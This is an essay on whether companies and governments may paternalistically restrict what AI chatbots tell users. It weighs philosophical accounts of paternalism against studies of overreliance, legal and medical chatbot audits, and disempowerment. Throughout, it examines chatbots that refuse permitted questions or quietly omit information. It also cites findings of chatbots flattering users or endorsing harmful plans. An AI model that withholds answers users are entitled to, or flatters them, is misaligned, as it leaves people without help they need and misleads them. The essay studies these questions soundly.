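Companies can't infer this kind of consent from a user's goals. On Shiffrin's account, taking and hiding a smoker's cigarettes without permission is paternalistic, even if the smoker has said they want to stop. Similarly, a user who mentions she is trying to spend less time online hasn't asked her chatbot to cut her off.

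### A product that nobody would choose

Suppose two medical chatbots are identical, including in price, except that one gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 questions and the other once in ten. A safety standard removes the worse one, which everyone would reject if they knew the figures.

No user has consented to the standard, so it is paternalistic on Dworkin's conditions if losing the product counts as an interference. On Quong's definition, it isn't paternalistic if users had no way of knowing the figures. Either way, it is easy to defend. Soft paternalism permits it because people who pick the worse chatbot don't know what they are choosing. Dworkin also describes a contractualist view, on which paternalism is justified if everyone would agree to it given suitable knowledge and motivation.

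The case is easy only because everyone would reject the product. Suppose instead that the worse chatbot is the only one that works in some users' first language, and that three users in 100 would keep it after learning how often it is wrong. Soft paternalism can justify removing it for the sake of the other 97, but it doesn't justify restricting the three for their own good. They lose the chatbot because a standard can't easily remove it for some users and leave it for others. Supporters of the standard have to show that it is fair to take the chatbot away from these three to make other people safer.

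### Companies and governments

A company can be paternalistic even when its users can go to a competitor. *Paternalism in the marketplace* (1988) gives the example of a merchant who refused to sell tropical fish to a customer because she thought he didn't change the water in his tank often enough. He was free to buy fish from someone else.

Under Dworkin's conditions, it is doubtful that the merchant interfered with the customer's liberty. Dworkin discusses a father who doubts that one of his children is good with money, so he leaves that child's share to another child to manage. The first child had no legal claim to the money, and the father does not seem to interfere with that child's liberty. Similarly, the customer had no claim to the merchant's fish, and a user has no claim to a company's answers.

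Quong's definition gives a different result. In one of his examples, someone won't lend a friend £50 for fear that the friend will spend it on heroin. The lender has every right to keep the money, but the refusal is still paternalistic because he doesn't trust the friend to run his own life. In an even milder case from Birks, you see someone looking for their melatonin gummies and don't say where they are because you think the gummies are bad for them. *Internal and External Paternalism* also counts omissions, so long as they limit a person's liberty or interfere with their decision-making.

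A company can therefore be within its rights to refuse and still be acting paternalistically. How much that matters depends largely on where else the user can get an answer. She loses only a minute if another chatbot will answer, but if every large company refuses the same question, or if it is midnight and she has nobody to ask, she may be little better off than if the law had forbidden the answer.

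She also has to know that the chatbot has refused. If it openly declines to give a dose, she can look elsewhere, but if it leaves the dose out of an otherwise complete answer, or quietly gives a vaguer answer, she may not realise that anything is missing. A hidden restriction therefore interferes with her choice more than an open refusal does, even when it withholds less.

*Paternalism in the marketplace* proposes "limited paternalism" as a professional ethic for sellers. As products become more complex, buyers depend more on sellers' superior knowledge, and this ethic would protect them from exploitation. A chatbot company similarly knows far more than its users about where its model fails. But it could share that knowledge, so knowing more doesn't by itself justify a refusal.

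Governments have a much harder time denying that they are interfering. A law can bind every provider in the country and punish those who disobey, so users can't avoid it by switching to a competitor. Officials can sometimes get a similar result by pressing companies to refuse certain requests voluntarily. The refusals would then look like separate business decisions, even though users would have no other provider to turn to.

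### Which restrictions need a paternalist justification

Grill discusses a test that Peter de Marneffe considered. It counts an action as paternalistic if the action is fully justified when the person's own good is included as a reason for it, but not when that good is left out. Grill objects that the test excludes unjustified interference, such as a meddlesome rule that does no good. The test works well for the narrower purpose of finding the restrictions that depend on a paternalist justification.

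A restriction on competent adults depends on a paternalistic justification if it takes away something they have not asked to lose, or makes it much harder to get, and would not be worth having just to protect other people, prevent deception or serve the company's own interests. A law against giving adults dosing advice probably fits this description. So does a company's refusal to answer legal or investment questions, if the company would answer them were it concerned only with its costs, although the interference is slight while competitors still answer. A ban on AI companions for adults who know they are talking to a program would also fit, unless the companions harmed someone else.

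A single restriction in this class can affect users who know very different amounts. If a law bans dosing advice, soft paternalism may be enough to defend withholding an answer from someone who misunderstands its risks because they think the chatbot looks up every dose in a medical database. But the woman with the bad back might know that the answer could be wrong, understand what ibuprofen can do to her blood pressure, and still want to read it. The government would have to accept hard paternalism to keep it from her for her own good.

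## The argument for restricting access

Anyone who wants to ban chatbots from giving dosing advice has an easier case to make under soft paternalism than under hard paternalism, since most people agree that someone may step in when a person doesn't know what they are doing. The argument has five premises:

1. If someone relies on a chatbot because of a false belief about how reliable it is, and can't readily correct that belief, their reliance is not fully voluntary.
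2. Many lay users rely on chatbots in this way.
3. In some identifiable area, such as drug doses, this reliance does more harm than access does good.
4. No less intrusive measure would prevent enough of the harm.
5. The company or government that imposes the restriction can identify that area better than users can.

The conclusion is that the company or government may restrict what chatbots tell the public in that area.

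Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them. The premises concern many users, but the restriction would also bind a nurse who knows exactly how far to trust the chatbot. A defender of the restriction must either argue that it is fair to burden informed users for the sake of the others, or give informed users a way past the restriction.

### Mill's unsafe bridge

The classic support for the premise about voluntariness is the unsafe bridge case in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thinks that if someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may seize them and turn them back. This hardly infringes the walker's liberty, because the walker does not want to fall into the river. This reason no longer applies once the walker knows about the danger.

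A false belief undermines a choice in this way only if the person would choose differently without it. In the earlier tax example, someone skipped a worthwhile check because they overestimated the chatbot's accuracy. If only $5 had been at stake, they would have skipped the check anyway, and relying on the answer would have been as voluntary as any other small decision.

Mill also limits when a bystander may intervene. If there is "not a certainty, but only a danger of mischief", he thinks others should only warn the person, who alone can judge whether the purpose is worth the risk. A chatbot that is wrong one time in 20 is like a bridge that holds for 19 walkers out of 20. On Mill's view, a company may make sure its users know about that risk, but may not deny them access. He makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect. These exceptions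 might cover a user in a mental-health crisis, but not most people who ask about ibuprofen.

### When a warning does not register

Suppose the chatbot warns the woman with the bad back and she carries on. She may not have read the warning, or she may not have believed it. She is like someone who crosses the bridge knowingly only if she understood the warning and decided that the answer was worth the risk.

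The philosopher Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), imagines someone about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. If they refused to believe her warning, she would pull their arm away. A soft paternalist can agree, because the drinker still has the false belief that made interfering permissible.

But if a company treats everyone who ignores a warning as uninformed, no user can count as informed, and soft paternalism turns into hard paternalism. Conly describes this happening with motorcycle helmets. Many riders who don't wear one know they risk grave injury, but supporters of helmet laws reply that these riders don't really appreciate the danger. She concludes that being informed is a matter of degree, with no clear line between the informed and the ignorant.

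A soft paternalist still has to decide which users understand the risks well enough to choose for themselves, and could do so with a test that doesn't depend on what the user then decides. For example, before stating a drug dose, the chatbot could ask the user how often it gets such questions wrong and what an overdose could do. A user who answers correctly and still wants to know the dose should get the information.

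Some people would pass this test and still rely too much. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire alert knew that the alert alone was not enough. They failed to act on this true belief, so the premise about false beliefs doesn't apply to them.

### How much a user has to know

The survey by Ryser and colleagues suggests that most users already know chatbots make mistakes. If knowing this in general is enough to make their reliance voluntary, the argument fails for most users.

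Users can knowingly accept the risk of a chatbot's errors without knowing which answers are wrong, though a defender of restricting access might argue otherwise. If users had to know which answers were wrong, nobody could knowingly take a risk on a chatbot. A patient who agrees to an operation may know that it kills one person in 100 without knowing who that person will be, and we still count the consent as informed.

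A more reasonable standard is that users should know roughly how often the chatbot is wrong on questions like theirs, and how much harm a wrong answer could do them. Knowing only its overall accuracy isn't enough, because errors cluster in certain kinds of question, and a user could badly underestimate the error rate on those. "Questions like theirs" could mean all questions about drug interactions, or only those about taking ibuprofen with one kind of blood pressure tablet. A narrower category gives the user a more useful figure, but it is less likely that anyone has measured it.

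The whole argument has a problem, because a company that has measured how often its chatbot is wrong about drug interactions can tell users the figure instead of restricting access, and users can then correct their false belief. A company that hasn't measured this may not know enough to decide where to restrict access. Defenders of restriction can answer this objection by showing that users don't take in the figure. The trials of warnings give this reply some support, but they tested general disclaimers, confidence labels and links, not a plain statement such as "This chatbot gets one in four questions about drug interactions wrong."

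### What the experiments support

There is good evidence that many lay users rely on false beliefs about chatbots, though it covers fewer people than the rates of overreliance suggest. People followed most of the planted errors they saw, but some had made the same mistake themselves and others had little reason to check. Steyvers's experiments provide more direct evidence, because readers consistently overestimated the model's accuracy. Jones and colleagues found that people who got no feedback didn't learn to discount a bad assistant. None of these experiments shows how many people would have acted differently if they had known the true error rate.

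Showing that access does more harm than good in some area is harder, because it requires comparing chatbots with what people would use instead. Tappin makes this point about flattery in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* A study in *Science* found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and concluded that such flattery was harmful. But whether a particular user is worse off depends on what they would have done without the chatbot, and some people would have gone to a friend who always takes their side.

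Health as a whole isn't clearly such an area. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people using their usual sources, and the models tested are now out of date.

Some legal questions are stronger candidates for restriction. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) started from 65 American court cases about people who gave legal help without a licence. They asked 23 chatbots for the same kinds of help, and a language model classified 58.4% of the 26,910 responses as legal advice that only a lawyer may give. Newer chatbots gave such advice more often.

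Four attorneys then reviewed ten conversations each and complained that the chatbots didn't ask for essential facts, much as Bean and colleagues found with symptoms. For example, when homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, chatbots suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy without asking whether the owners could afford to keep the house. One chatbot recommended a threat that an attorney thought might count as extortion.

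Immigration may be the best candidate for restriction. Someone who files the wrong form can draw the attention of officials who want to deport them, so acting on a wrong answer could be much worse than getting no answer. But people can also lose the chance of legal residence by missing a deadline that a chatbot might have told them about. We can't tell from the audit which effect is larger, because it had no real users and no comparison with what people do when they can't afford a lawyer. Escher and colleagues cite evidence that people who draft court documents with AI get worse results, though these people may also have weaker cases.

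The trials of warnings and links make it plausible that messages to users won't prevent enough harm. But companies can also change how a chatbot behaves, which may be less intrusive than a refusal. Google's symptom chatbots did better when they asked for missing details, and the attorneys' complaints suggest legal chatbots could improve the same way.

Professionals could also supervise chatbots. Utah is piloting a chatbot, made by Doctronic, that renews prescriptions. According to The Next Web (2026), doctors review every renewal in the first phase but only 5 to 10% in the last. Anyone defending an outright ban has to show that measures like these would also fail, and in most areas nobody has tested them.

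### Prescription drugs and professional licences

When officials require a prescription, they decide that lay people can't judge a drug's risks for themselves. Conly thinks we accept these rules because medicine is complicated and most people can't properly understand the facts about a drug, even after reading a lot about it online. Some lawyers want similar control over chatbots. Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should be obliged to act against ChatGPT Health as an unregulated medical device.

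But dangerous drugs are much easier to identify than dangerous areas of conversation. A regulator can examine trials of a drug on thousands of patients, and the tablet stays the same after approval. A chatbot's accuracy varies from one model to the next and with the wording of a question. Prescription rules also let a doctor give the drug to a patient who needs it, whereas nobody can lift a chatbot's blanket refusal for one user.

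Prescription rules also restrict access to drugs but not to information about them, so a patient may read anything published about a drug she can't buy. A ban on dosing advice would go further by restricting information. Mill thought that if people may do something, others must be free to advise them to do it, although he was less sure about advisers who profit from encouraging harm. His doubt might apply to a chatbot that flatters users to keep them talking, but hardly to one that answers a question about ibuprofen.

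Mill wouldn't have accepted prescription rules as a model. He approved of warning labels on poisons, since no buyer could want to be unaware that the contents were poisonous. But he objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because it would always be expensive and sometimes impossible to get. If chatbots refused to discuss doses, someone who can't reach a doctor at midnight would be in much the same position as a buyer who couldn't get a certificate.

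Professional licensing instead tests the adviser. In the United States, anyone may explain the law in general, but usually only a licensed lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation. Lawyers must pass exams and keep clients' information confidential, and they can be sued for malpractice. Escher and colleagues point out that chatbot users have none of these protections. One attorney objected to a chatbot that asked an immigrant about arrests and overstayed visas, because no duty of confidentiality would keep the answers private.

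The law sometimes accepts a disclaimer in place of these protections. After a federal court ruled in 1999 that a program for drafting wills and similar documents amounted to practising law, Texas exempted software that carried a disclaimer. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) concludes that stating that a chatbot is not for medical advice is enough to keep it outside the European Union's medical device rules. Since disclaimers have had little consistent effect on users, such exemptions probably protect companies better than they protect the public.

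Governments could instead license chatbots that pass a test. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* describes bills in Idaho and Iowa that would license AI systems to diagnose or prescribe without human supervision, and would require audits. Licensing would mean governments don't have to decide which topics are too dangerous for lay people. But the tests would have to include lay users, because a model that does well alone may still give poor results when lay people use it, as happened in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

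The history of licensing is also a reason to ask whose interests a restriction is meant to serve. Escher and colleagues cite research finding that lawyers made more complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers did, and that most enforcement officials reported few serious injuries to consumers in a year. Mill thought it too dangerous to let governments exclude anyone from a profession for lack of qualifications. He preferred public certificates, which people could give as much weight as they liked.

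Officials and companies don't agree on which areas are dangerous. According to the campaign group Public Citizen (2026), Utah launched its prescription pilot without consulting the state's medical licensing board, which has since called for the pilot to be suspended.

In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) found a similar split among companies. In 900 scripted conversations, a distressed user who felt looked down on asked for help to buy a luxury item, meet someone famous or change their body with appetite suppressants and perhaps surgery. Claude 4.6 never supported the plan, while GPT 5.4 did so in 91% of conversations and Grok 4.1 in 99%. The experiment used only three scripts, each repeated 100 times per model, and no real users, so it can't show which response was best. The companies may also differ more in their values than in what they know.

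The premise requires only that whoever restricts access can judge better than users, who may know almost nothing about where a chatbot fails. The premise is most plausible for a company that has tested its model with lay users on the questions it wants to block. A government would have to get those results from the company or run its own tests.

### Conly's case from predictable error

Conly defends hard paternalism by arguing that people reason badly in predictable ways and that education often fails to cure this. Her example is smokers, most of whom know the risk and wish they had never started. Her defence therefore doesn't depend on users' ignorance. She thinks the state may force people to obey a law if it would help them reach their own goals better than they can by themselves and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and she would make cigarettes illegal on those grounds.

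Conly's argument covers people whom soft paternalism leaves out, such as the pilots and perhaps the many participants who never opened a source link. In her view, it doesn't matter whether such people lack information or fail to use it, since either way they may act against their own goals.

But chatbots differ from cigarettes because their wrong answers come mixed with a much larger number of right ones, while smokers who wish they had never started would lose little they value if cigarettes disappeared. In the earlier calculation from Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a chatbot that was right 90% of the time prevented about 16 errors for each one it caused. Conly's argument does not need the premise about voluntariness, but it still needs the premise about harm, because she accepts a cost–benefit test as the only limit on paternalism. She would still have to show that access to a particular kind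 of answer does net harm.

Gerald Dworkin, reviewing *Against Autonomy*, objects to the punishments that such laws require. A reckless driver deserves punishment for endangering others, but it is much harder to justify punishing someone for being imprudent with their own life. Conly would reply that the state can punish the manufacturer instead of the smoker. Dworkin calls this an improvement, but points out that the state would then jail people for supplying a product to willing customers, on the grounds that the customers make bad decisions. An executive punished because a chatbot gave accurate dosing advice to an adult who wanted it could make the same complaint.

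### Helping some users at little cost to others

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, defend a more modest view called asymmetric paternalism. It favours rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to everyone else. They apply it to retirement savings, consumer protection and family law.

Suppose that 20 in every 100 people who ask a chatbot about doses would misuse the answer. Asking all 100 a short question to check their understanding prevents an average of $3 worth of harm to each of the 20 and takes five cents' worth of time from each of the other 80, for a total benefit of $60 and a total cost of $4. Refusing to answer prevents $5 worth of harm to each of the 20 but deprives each of the other 80 of an answer worth $2, for a total benefit of $100 and a total cost of $160.

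If more than about 29 people in 100 would misuse the answer, refusing would do more good than harm overall. It still wouldn't count as asymmetric paternalism, because each careful user would lose just as much as before. Asymmetric paternalism therefore favours questions, short delays and cautious settings that users can easily turn off. It supports a refusal only when careful users lose very little, perhaps because they can get the answer just as easily elsewhere, in which case careless users probably can too.

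### Restriction in defence of autonomy

Some critics argue that chatbots themselves threaten autonomy, so limiting them could leave people freer. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue that a chatbot's single confident answer hides other points of view and weakens users' ability to seek them out. They add that people treat a chatbot as a competent partner in conversation even when they know it is automated. If so, telling users that it is automated won't be enough to protect them. Their proposed remedies include specialised tools and institutional safeguards.

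The best evidence on this is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* treats a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

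A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a severe case, a chatbot might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might hand over decisions in many parts of life. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user regretting sending a message that Claude had written.

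| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
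| Severely vulnerable user | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% of conversations on the topic |
| Moderate or severe potential, health and wellness | About 5% of conversations on the topic |
| Moderate or severe potential, software development | Under 1% of conversations on the topic |

Rates this low can still affect many people. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. The true rate of harm may also be higher than the signs suggest, because people who regret a decision may never tell the chatbot, and people who still hold a false belief won't express regret about it.

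But misclassification can also distort low rates. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this measure treats "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing. The study also covers only one company's chatbot, and doesn't compare it with other sources people might have consulted, such as friends or online forums.

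Users often asked for the responses that worried the researchers, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "what should I do". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of approving ratings than average. This suggests that companies can't rely on users' approval to detect the problem. But these users weren't necessarily acting against their own values, since an adult may sensibly choose to defer to someone else. The clearest evidence of lost autonomy comes from users who sent messages that Claude had written and then said things like "it wasn't me".

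Mill thought the law should limit freedom for the sake of freedom in one case, by refusing to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would give up all his later liberty in a single act. Someone who lets a chatbot write a message to an ex-partner gives up much less, and can write the next one without help. Mill's reasoning applies more closely to users who say they can't get through the day without the chatbot, although, unlike a slave, they can still leave.

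The study therefore supports limiting how chatbots respond in particular conversations more than it supports banning whole topics. For every health conversation with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, a ban on the topic would also remove about 19 with little or no potential. A rule against confirming delusions of persecution would leave almost all of the low-potential conversations untouched, and it would apply mainly to people whom Mill's exceptions might cover.

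## The arguments against restricting access

A rule that stops chatbots from confirming delusions would not affect the woman who asked about ibuprofen, but a ban on dosing advice would leave her without an answer. Critics of such bans can make six arguments, based on respect, local knowledge, diversity, alternatives, inquiry and official error. The evidence on how people use chatbots weakens some of these much more than others.

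### Respect

Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong both think that paternalism can wrong people even when it helps them. On Shiffrin's account, a paternalist takes over a decision that belongs to someone else because they think their own judgement is better, and this is disrespectful. According to Turner's *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024), Quong defines paternalism as involving a negative judgement about someone's abilities. He argues that making this judgement either lowers the person's moral status or denies that it equals one's own, and that both are wrong. Paternalism is therefore presumptively wrong, though large enough benefits could still justify it.

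Turner denies that judging someone to choose badly affects their moral status, because people are moral equals whatever their abilities. It is also hard to see how acting on a well-supported belief could be wrong merely because the belief is unflattering.

The unflattering belief that chatbot users often can't tell right answers from wrong ones outside their own field is true of nearly everyone. A cardiologist may not notice a wrong answer about tenancy law, and an official who drafts a rule on medical chatbots would probably miss the same errors as the public. Turner points out that legislators can recognise their own weaknesses and correct for them along with everyone else's. Bishop (2024) defends some censorship in a similar way in *Adding Insult to Injury*. A supervisor who marks dozens of mistakes in a doctoral thesis doesn't insult the student if both know that theses are hard and mistakes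 are normal.

Bishop accepts that people take more pride in some abilities than in others, and that doubting whether someone can look after their own health is more insulting than doubting whether they read the fine print. Many chatbot restrictions concern health, but a company can doubt that a user would spot a wrong dose without doubting that she can look after herself.

The complaint is much stronger once a user has shown that she understands the risk. If the chatbot still refuses for her own good, the company can't explain the refusal by saying that everyone makes mistakes, because it is overruling her informed decision.

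The insult of being treated as knowing less can't be the whole objection. Turner, in *On the expressive theory of paternalism*, criticises the view that an act is paternalistic because it expresses that the actor knows better. On that view, nobody could be paternalistic in secret, and a government could remove the objection with clever public relations. A chatbot that quietly leaves a dose out of its answer expresses nothing to the user, yet she has more to complain about than if it had refused openly.

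### Local knowledge

Mill thought each adult is "the person most interested in his own well-being". People also know their own aims and circumstances better than outsiders do, and good decisions depend on both, so outsiders who overrule them will often choose worse. In *Three arguments against prescription requirements*, the philosopher Flanigan gives the example of a cancer patient who refuses chemotherapy to preserve her fertility. Her doctor knows more than she does about the cancer but less about how much she wants a child.

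The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman use this point to argue against modern paternalists who want to correct people's biases. To correct biases well, officials would need to know what each person really wants, how strong each bias is, and what the person already does to counter it. For example, someone who knows they believe chatbots too readily may already ring a pharmacist before taking any new tablet.

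These arguments apply mainly to people's goals, whereas a chatbot's errors are mostly about facts. The woman with the bad back knows how much it hurts and whether she can afford to miss work, but she doesn't know what ibuprofen does to her blood pressure. When she applies the earlier rule for when to check an answer, she is the best judge of how burdensome a check would be, but a company that has tested its chatbot knows better than she does how often it is wrong.

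Whether a 5% chance of error is acceptable depends partly on a person's values. Flanigan argues in *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (Cato Unbound, 2017) that drug regulators may be experts on medicine but are not experts on people's values, so they can't decide for everyone whether a risk is worth taking. The same is true of chatbot companies, which gives them a good reason to publish their error rates and let users decide. This argument does little to justify continuing to offer answers that are usually wrong, since those serve almost nobody's aims.

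### Diversity

A single rule also treats very different people alike. Quong calls the state a blunt instrument because it usually can't check who needs protecting, so it restricts people who choose well along with those who don't. He compares this to imprisoning every member of a racial group because one unidentified member has committed a crime.

Turner replies that imprisonment violates the rights of innocent people and stigmatises a group, while a general law requiring seatbelts does neither. A general law may even be more respectful than one aimed at careless drivers, because it implies that some people are careless without identifying them. Singling out the careless drivers would damage their standing with their neighbours.

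That answers the objection that restricting access is disrespectful, but not the objection that it burdens users. Wearing a seatbelt delays a careful driver by a few seconds, whereas a chatbot's refusal could deprive a nurse of an answer she needs and knows how to check. Turner accepts that a policy isn't justified if the loss of liberty outweighs the benefits.

Software can also treat people differently more easily than a traffic law can. A company could use someone's spelling or past conversations to guess whether they are competent, but the guesses would often be wrong and would single people out in the way Turner warns against. Asking everyone a short question, in line with asymmetric paternalism, avoids this because nobody has to decide in advance who is careful. Where such a question works, the diversity argument is a strong objection to a blanket refusal. The argument is weaker where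 careless users would click past the question, because any rule then either burdens careful users or leaves careless ones unprotected.

### Alternatives

People who can't afford a doctor or lawyer lose the most when a chatbot refuses to answer. The argument from alternatives is that a restriction harms them if the chatbot gives better answers than whatever they would use instead, which for many people would be a guess.

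Legal advice is a good example because so many people go without it. In the United States, the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income people got too little or no legal help for 92% of their serious civil legal problems.

*Who Wants a Robo-Lawyer Now?* (Dai, 2024) describes a similar shortage in China. The government wanted a legal adviser on site in each of more than 690,000 villages and nearly 120,000 urban communities by 2025. In 2022 the country had about 650,000 lawyers and 56,000 grassroots legal workers, too few for one per community even if they had all given up their other work. From September 2023, officials in Yunnan province put chatbots in legal service stations in more than 14,000 villages. According to press reports that Dai cites, the chatbots gave at least 620,000 free consultations in roughly the first two months, or about 44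 per village.

These figures measure demand rather than quality. Dai reports that nobody had rigorously evaluated an older automated service that had produced nearly 4.8 million legal opinions by May 2024. People without a lawyer are also less able to repair the damage from a wrong answer.

A restriction can do net harm even when it helps most of the people it affects. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot a question that it answers correctly 90% of the time. If it refused, 75 of them would call a professional who is right 98% of the time. The other 25 have no professional to call, so they would guess and be right 60% of the time. The refusal would prevent six errors among the people who can call a professional and cause 7.5 among those who can't.

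This argument is the hardest of the six to answer, because supporters of restriction also want people to be better off. But it depends on a comparison that researchers have rarely made. It would not justify access to a chatbot that did worse than guessing, and a free advice line with short waits could reverse the result of that comparison.

### Refusals to people in distress

A refusal may itself harm someone in crisis. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of planning or intending suicide. That would be about a million people a week, based on the paper's figure of 700 million weekly users in July 2025.

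Ni and Yang describe a user who felt deeply understood by a chatbot until a safety warning suddenly cut off the conversation. They argue that an abrupt refusal can feel like rejection, increase distress and discourage people from seeking help again. A therapist who ended treatment without a transition would be abandoning the patient, and they think a chatbot that cuts off someone who has confided in it can have a similar effect.

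Under one proposal, the chatbot would explain its limits early, acknowledge the person's feelings, and say plainly that a safety rule applies. It would then offer a choice of next steps, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline.

The paper is conceptual and relies largely on one anonymous post and quotations from other work, so it can't show how often refusals cause harm or whether continuing the conversation would have been safer. The allegations in *Raine v. OpenAI* suggest that a chatbot may also do harm by continuing. A trial could compare abrupt refusals with gradual ones by recording how many people then contacted a helpline or a friend. In the meantime, there is a good case for refusing more gently, but not for giving people in crisis whatever they ask for.

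### Inquiry

A ban on dosing advice stops people from learning something, whereas a prescription rule stops them from doing something. In 1972 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that two kinds of harm can't justify legal limits on expression: the harm of coming to believe something false, and the harm from acts that people commit because the expression persuaded them those acts were worth doing. He thought that autonomous people could not let the state decide what they should believe.

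Thomas Nagel bases a similar view on people's status as thinking beings. Bishop quotes his claim that each person should have "the responsibility to make up his own mind".

Scanlon's principle doesn't protect all speech. In one of his examples, the state may stop an inventor from handing out a simple recipe for nerve gas, because the recipe gives people the means to act and not a reason to. An answer about ibuprofen could give the woman either one, depending on whether she asked if she should take it or how much to take. Scanlon later decided that the principle was too strong, partly because it would rule out laws against deceptive advertising.

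The principle also depends on listeners being able to weigh what they hear. A reader who finds two articles on a drug can compare them, but most participants in the chatbot experiments didn't open any sources, and their confidence rose whether the answer was right or wrong. Even so, blocking the answer wouldn't help them weigh evidence.

Supporters of restriction may reply that they would allow general information and bar only tailored advice, as the rules on legal practice do. The R Street Institute, a think tank that campaigns against heavy regulation, argues that American free-speech law protects tailored advice too. It cites *Hines v. Pardue*, in which a court ruled against a Texas law that stopped a vet from giving online advice about animals the vet hadn't examined. But that case concerned a trained person's right to speak, so it doesn't settle how courts should treat a chatbot's answers,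 let alone whether restricting them would be wrong.

Even lawyers find it hard to separate legal information from legal advice. *To Advise or Not to Advise?*, a University of Washington paper, describes workshops in which 20 legal experts reviewed real questions from an online forum and possible chatbot replies. They largely agreed that a chatbot may give general legal information, much as a search engine does, but that advice on a particular case takes professional judgement. The researchers admit that the distinction is "somewhat blurry".

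The same experts mostly wanted chatbots to ask follow-up questions, since lay people leave out facts that matter. One expert described an immigrant charged with drunk driving, whose best plea could depend entirely on their immigration status. But the more detail a chatbot has about someone's case, the more its answer resembles professional advice. A ban on tailored advice could therefore prevent one of the most promising improvements. Google's symptom chatbots were more accurate when they asked for missing details. General information is also less useful to someone who can't tell which parts apply to them.

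The inquiry argument is therefore strong against laws that keep published facts from adults, but weaker against standards for tailored answers. It gives users no claim against a company that chooses not to answer, unless the government has pressured it to refuse.

### Official error

Real regulators may not improve on users' choices, even if a perfect one could. Officials can misjudge a new technology, and the professions that advise them may gain from keeping competitors out. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because they are easier to blame for deaths from a drug they approved than for deaths during a delay. Flanigan points out in Cato Unbound that when a patient dies waiting for a drug's approval, the death seems to be due to the disease and not to the delay. Harm from a chatbot's refusal would be just as hard to see as harm from a delayed approval.

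Flanigan's main evidence comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who compared middle-income countries that enforced prescription laws with countries that didn't. Poisoning deaths were 50 to 100% higher in the countries that enforced the laws. Peltzman suggested that people take more potent drugs, and worry less about them, when a doctor has approved them.

This is weak evidence that prescription rules cause poisonings. The eight countries that enforced them included Japan, Italy and Israel, while the 13 others included Peru, Egypt and the Philippines, and the two groups may have differed in which drugs people could get and how carefully doctors recorded causes of death. Still, the finding shows that officials can't assume a restriction saves lives.

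Officials can make mistakes, which is a reason to make them publish their evidence and to let restrictions lapse unless new tests support them. But companies and users make mistakes too, so the risk of official error isn't enough to rule out every restriction. These safeguards matter more for chatbots than for drugs, since a rule based on one model's errors may outlast the model by years.

### What happened with consumer genetic tests

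The United States has already had a similar dispute over 23andMe, a company that sold kits that let people post a saliva sample and read about their genetic risks online, without a doctor. By November 2013 it was advertising reports on 254 diseases and conditions. That month, the US Food and Drug Administration sent a *Warning Letter* (2013) telling the company to stop marketing the service until it had authorisation.

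The agency warned that a woman wrongly told she had a high genetic risk of breast cancer might have unnecessary surgery, and that one wrongly told she didn't might ignore a real danger. It also warned that patients might change their own dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and suffer a clot or a bleed.

Some of these fears were about inaccurate tests and others about what customers might do with accurate ones. The FDA had good reason to worry about accuracy. 23andMe still hadn't shown that its tests worked for their intended uses more than five years after it began selling the service, and after more than 14 meetings and calls and hundreds of emails. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *The FDA and 23andMe* separates the two concerns and asks what would justify the agency's position if the company proved its tests accurate.

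Researchers had already studied how people react to such results. In the REVEAL trials, adult children of people with Alzheimer's disease learned whether they carried a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk of the disease. The first trial also had a comparison group who didn't get their results. People who learned they carried the variant were no more likely than the others to have a clinically meaningful rise in anxiety or depression.

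However, *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* notes that studies of this kind excluded people with serious anxiety or depression, and that most participants were well educated. It also reports that learning their result could worsen people's scores on memory tests and their view of their own memory. And the REVEAL participants received counselling, while 23andMe's customers read their results alone.

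The PGen study followed actual customers of 23andMe and a competitor, Pathway Genomics. *The impact of direct-to-consumer personal genomic testing on perceived risk* reports that 1,464 new customers completed a first survey in 2012, and 1,042 answered again six months after seeing their results. Jenny Ostergren and colleagues gave customers made-up test reports to interpret. Thomas (2015) reports in *Consumers of commercial genetic tests understand more than many believe* that the customers mostly interpreted them correctly.

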